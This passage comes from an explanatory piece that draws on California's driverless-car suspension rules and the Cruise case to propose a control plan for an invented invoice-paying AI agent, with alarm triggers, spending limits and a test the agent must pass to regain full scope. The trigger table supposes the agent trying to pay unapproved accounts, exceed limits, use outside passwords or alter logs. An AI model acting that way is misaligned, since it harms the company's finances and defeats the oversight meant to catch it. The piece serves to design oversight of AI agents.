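The 2026 rules also allow the DMV to take smaller steps. It can reduce the number of vehicles, restrict where, when or in what weather they operate, or require a test driver or support worker in the car. The manufacturer can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it corrected the problem. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, which gives the manufacturer two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The closure lasts for a stated period, which is reasonable because it responds to an outside emergency rather than a fault in the cars.

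The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it suspends a commercial permit, but it can suspend one immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The rules define this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars continue operating before an investigation can finish. The manufacturer then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force meanwhile.

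Several of these arrangements would work for software agents. A deployer can return an agent to supervised work instead of removing it, act on a serious danger before knowing the cause, and give the provider a prompt chance to respond. A misleading incident report should itself be a reason for suspension, because it makes the provider's other evidence less credible. The deployer can also limit a suspension to the faulty versions, as California limits a recall-based suspension to the recalled vehicles.

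Cruise's suspension came 16 working days after the collision. That would be much too slow for payments, because the invoice agent would make 1,600 of them in that time. Cruise's incomplete disclosure may explain some of the delay, which is another reason for the company deploying the agent to keep its own records.

California's treatment of expiry and updates is also a poor model for software agents. Testing permits last two years, but commercial permits remain valid until the DMV suspends or revokes them or the manufacturer gives them up. A manufacturer needs new approval for listed changes, such as adding an area, type of road or model of vehicle, but software updates aren't listed, even though an update is often the most important change to an agent.

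A public regulator also has less to lose from a suspension than a deployer does. A deployer gives up its own savings when it stops an agent, so it needs rules fixed in advance more than a regulator does.

### A response plan for the invoice agent

The invented company could adopt the following plan.

| Trigger | Automatic response | Who may restore the limits |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM alarm | Staff approve every payment, up to the number they have time to read | Finance director and auditor, after the test below |
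| Four bad payments in a day | Suspension; the bank holds queued payments | The same two people, after the test |
| An attempt to pay an unapproved account or exceed the daily limit, use of an outside password, or altered logs | The same, and the company cancels the agent's passwords | The same two people, after the provider has explained the event and the agent has passed the test |
| Staff catch fewer than 18 of 20 planted errors | At most 10 payments a day, each needing approval | Auditor, once staff pass a new set |
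| New model, instructions or tools | 10 payments and $4,000 a day, each needing approval | Finance director, after a successful replay and one week |
| Bond smaller than the maximum credible loss | Volume falls to what the bond covers | Nobody needs to; limits return when the provider refills the bond |
| Full-scope permission expires | 50 payments and $75,000 a day | Finance director, after a review |

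To regain full scope after an alarm or suspension, the agent would have to pass this test:

1. The provider identifies the cause, corrects it and shows that the agent now handles the failed cases correctly.
2. The agent replays the 3,000 stored invoices with at most five errors, including at most three on the 300 complicated ones.
3. It prepares 200 new payments for approval, at 40 a day, and makes at most one error. Staff also catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors.
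4. The company waits five working days for late errors to surface, then allows 50 payments a day for 20 days with the usual triggers in force.

An agent that still got 2% of payments wrong would almost certainly fail the replay. If its fault appeared only in live work, it would have about a 9% chance of passing the third step, compared with 98% for an agent with a 0.1% error rate. If it passed, the CUSUM chart would have a good chance of catching it during the last step's 1,000 payments, since the chart detects a 2% error rate after about 280 payments on average.

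A few unrelated errors by a sound agent can also set off a CUSUM alarm, and the full test would then waste more than a month. If staff find no common cause and the agent passes the replay, the company can restore full scope at once. It should restart the score at 2 instead of zero, so that two more errors in quick succession bring the approvals back.

If a suspended agent's provider can't explain the fault, the agent should return to the shadow run, where it pays nothing. A second suspension for the same cause within a year should lead to withdrawal, because the first repair evidently didn't work.
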